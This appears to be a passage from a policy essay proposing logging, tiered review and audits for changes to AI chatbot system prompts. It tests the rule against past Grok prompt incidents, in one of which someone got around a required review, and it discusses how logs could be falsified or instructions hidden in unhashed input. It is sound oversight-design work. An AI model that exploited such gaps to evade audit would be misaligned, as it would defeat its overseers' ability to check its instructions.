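The regulator would receive notices but would not approve edits. A company could always return to the last version that had passed its tests, and would have to be able to do so within an hour. Similarly, under a 2016 FDA draft, a software change that only restored the most recently cleared version was unlikely to need a new submission, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

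The quick test is for edits that look harmless. An instruction to be brief looks like a change of style, but if it made Northline's assistant stop giving injured passengers the emergency number, the test would move the edit up to the review tier. Chatbots' answers vary even when the prompt hasn't changed, so the company would first have to measure how often that happens.

To address ESMA's concern about small adjustments, the company would compare each new version with the last one that passed a full review. Suppose three edits to Northline's tone each change 2% of the answers about injuries, and the effects add up. Each edit alone stays below the 5% threshold, but the third version differs from the last reviewed one in 6% of those answers, which exceeds it.

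The rule would also apply to the complete text that reaches the model, whichever file or program supplied it. Otherwise it might not cover cases like Grok's in July 2025, when the prompt changed without anyone editing it.

### The rule applied to four past changes

| Change | Tier | Likely effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Review | Probably stopped |
| Grok, May 2025 | Review, and notice if Grok had enough users | Stopped if software blocked unapproved edits; otherwise only recorded |
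| Grok, July 2025 | Review | Possibly stopped, probably shortened |
| Claude Code's length limits, April 2026 | Log | Only recorded |

The February edit named two political figures, so it belonged in the review tier, where someone other than the author would have had to approve it. xAI disowned the line once users found it. If a reviewer missed the line, as one account suggests, a test question about who spreads misinformation could still have caught it. A reviewer who wanted to protect Musk could have let it through, but their signature would have been on the approval.

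xAI already required a review in May, and somebody got around it. That person could have ignored a legal duty just as easily. The rule would have stopped the edit only if xAI's servers had rejected any prompt without a recorded approval. If the person had bypassed that control too, a separate record of what the servers sent to the model would at least have preserved the edit's wording, which xAI never published.

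The July case is harder to judge. Software that compared the complete text before and after the code update would have flagged the three revived instructions. A reviewer might still have accepted them, because Grok's official prompt at the time already included an instruction to be politically incorrect. Tests on polite questions might have found nothing. The rule would have been more useful once the antisemitic replies began. xAI let Grok keep posting for roughly three hours or more after its staff noticed the problem, so a one-hour limit would have cut about two of the 16 hours.

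Anthropic's length limits for Claude Code did not involve safety, politics or vulnerable users, so the rule would have required only a log entry. Anthropic had tested the change for weeks anyway. The law would have to require hundreds of programming tests for a change of style to catch a 3% loss of coding ability. A legislature could reasonably leave such losses to Anthropic and its customers, who complained when the product got worse and could switch to another one.

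### Who would have to comply

Under EU rules on financial trading, a firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it, and ESMA adds that no contract can transfer that responsibility. By the same reasoning, Northline would be responsible for its own prompt, even though another company runs the AI model.

The alternative is to make the supplier responsible. A firm that gives its clients direct electronic access to a market must ensure that those clients follow the rules. If the law treated AI companies the same way, OpenAI would have to supervise the prompts of every business that uses its API. It would probably respond by restricting small customers, who bring in little money and are expensive to check.

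A simpler arrangement would make each company responsible for the instructions it writes. OpenAI would log its hidden instructions and tell developers when they changed, so Northline could retest its assistant. Northline would only have to keep old versions of its prompt, and the supplier's software could do that automatically. The full rule would apply to developers with large audiences.

The number of users can't be the only test, though. A companion app with 50,000 teenage users could do more harm through one bad edit than an email tool with 20 million users. So the full rule should also cover smaller products made for children or people seeking help with their health.

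Models that anyone can download raise another difficulty, which Abraham and Bucknall leave to later work. Meta cannot log what a stranger does with a copy of its model. A company that runs a copy as a public service could keep the log instead, but nobody would have a record of copies that people run privately.

### Making the log hard to falsify

A company under investigation might be tempted to rewrite its log. Hashes, codes that change whenever the underlying text changes, make this much harder. Each log entry can include the hash of the previous entry, so anyone who alters an old entry must recompute every later hash. If the company also sends the newest hash to a regulator each day, an altered log will no longer match the hashes the regulator holds. The regulator doesn't need to see the prompts to make this comparison.

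The hashes show that nobody has changed the log since the company sent them, but not that the log was accurate in the first place. Regulation 156 partly solves this problem for cars. Carmakers keep an auditable register of software versions with checksums or hashes, and an inspector can read a software identifier through a standard port in the car. A chatbot has no such port, so outsiders have to take the company's word that its log is accurate.

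An auditor with access to the company's servers could compare the text sent to the model with the log. Software could compute the hash for every conversation and raise an alarm when no log entry matched. Checking only a small sample could easily miss a brief change. If somebody ran an unlogged prompt for five hours in a year, an auditor who checked 300 random conversations from that year would have only about a 16% chance of finding one that used it.

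Some parts of the input, such as the date, search results and notes about the user, differ between conversations. The software would have to leave these parts out of the hash, so a dishonest employee could hide an instruction in them. Auditors would need to inspect them separately.

### Audits and penalties

Trading firms assess their own systems every year. Their risk staff write a report, internal auditors (if the firm has any) check it, and senior managers approve it. The UN rules rely more on outsiders, since the approval authority can check a carmaker's update process at any time and withdraw its certificate.

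Auditors of prompt changes would be most useful for finding edits that the company had placed in too low a tier. If 2% of the changes in the log tier belonged in a higher one, a random sample of 150 from the log would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a sample that size could easily miss a single partisan instruction among thousands of harmless edits, so auditors should also search the whole log for the names of candidates, parties and public figures.

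Penalties should fall mainly on companies that leave changes out of the log, falsify entries or skip approval. If a company had to pay for every edit that turned out badly, its staff would have a reason to write vague entries and avoid looking for faults. People harmed by an edit could still sue. Fines for very large companies would have to depend on revenue, since a fixed sum might cost less than complying.

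FedRAMP also has a nonfinancial penalty, which is that it may make a provider under a formal corrective action plan wait longer before significant changes or submit them for approval. An AI regulator could likewise require advance approval only for companies that had broken the rule. In the United States, courts might well object to officials approving political instructions, so more frequent audits would be a safer penalty.

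### What it would cost

Suppose a company makes 1,000 prompt edits a year, of which 100 need review. If each review requires a paired test that costs $2,400, as it would for a programming assistant, and a day of staff time worth $1,000, the total is $340,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a $500 million-revenue company. Reviewing all 1,000 edits this way would cost ten times as much.

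The edit counts and staff costs are invented, and they don't include the work of building the log and the automatic tests. Companies that already save every version of their software would have much less to build. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to the costs, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility, and reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for changes, though they don't claim that AI carries the same risks.

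Delay may be a greater burden than testing. Under the illustrative rule, a large company wanting to change how its chatbot discussed an election would have to wait five working days, unless harm had already begun. FedRAMP's experience suggests that when waiting becomes too burdensome, companies build a separate product for the customers whose regulator requires the wait. An AI company might similarly release changes later in a country with a slow process, or save up its edits and release them together. The regulator should therefore shorten the five days if it rarely acts on the notices it receives.
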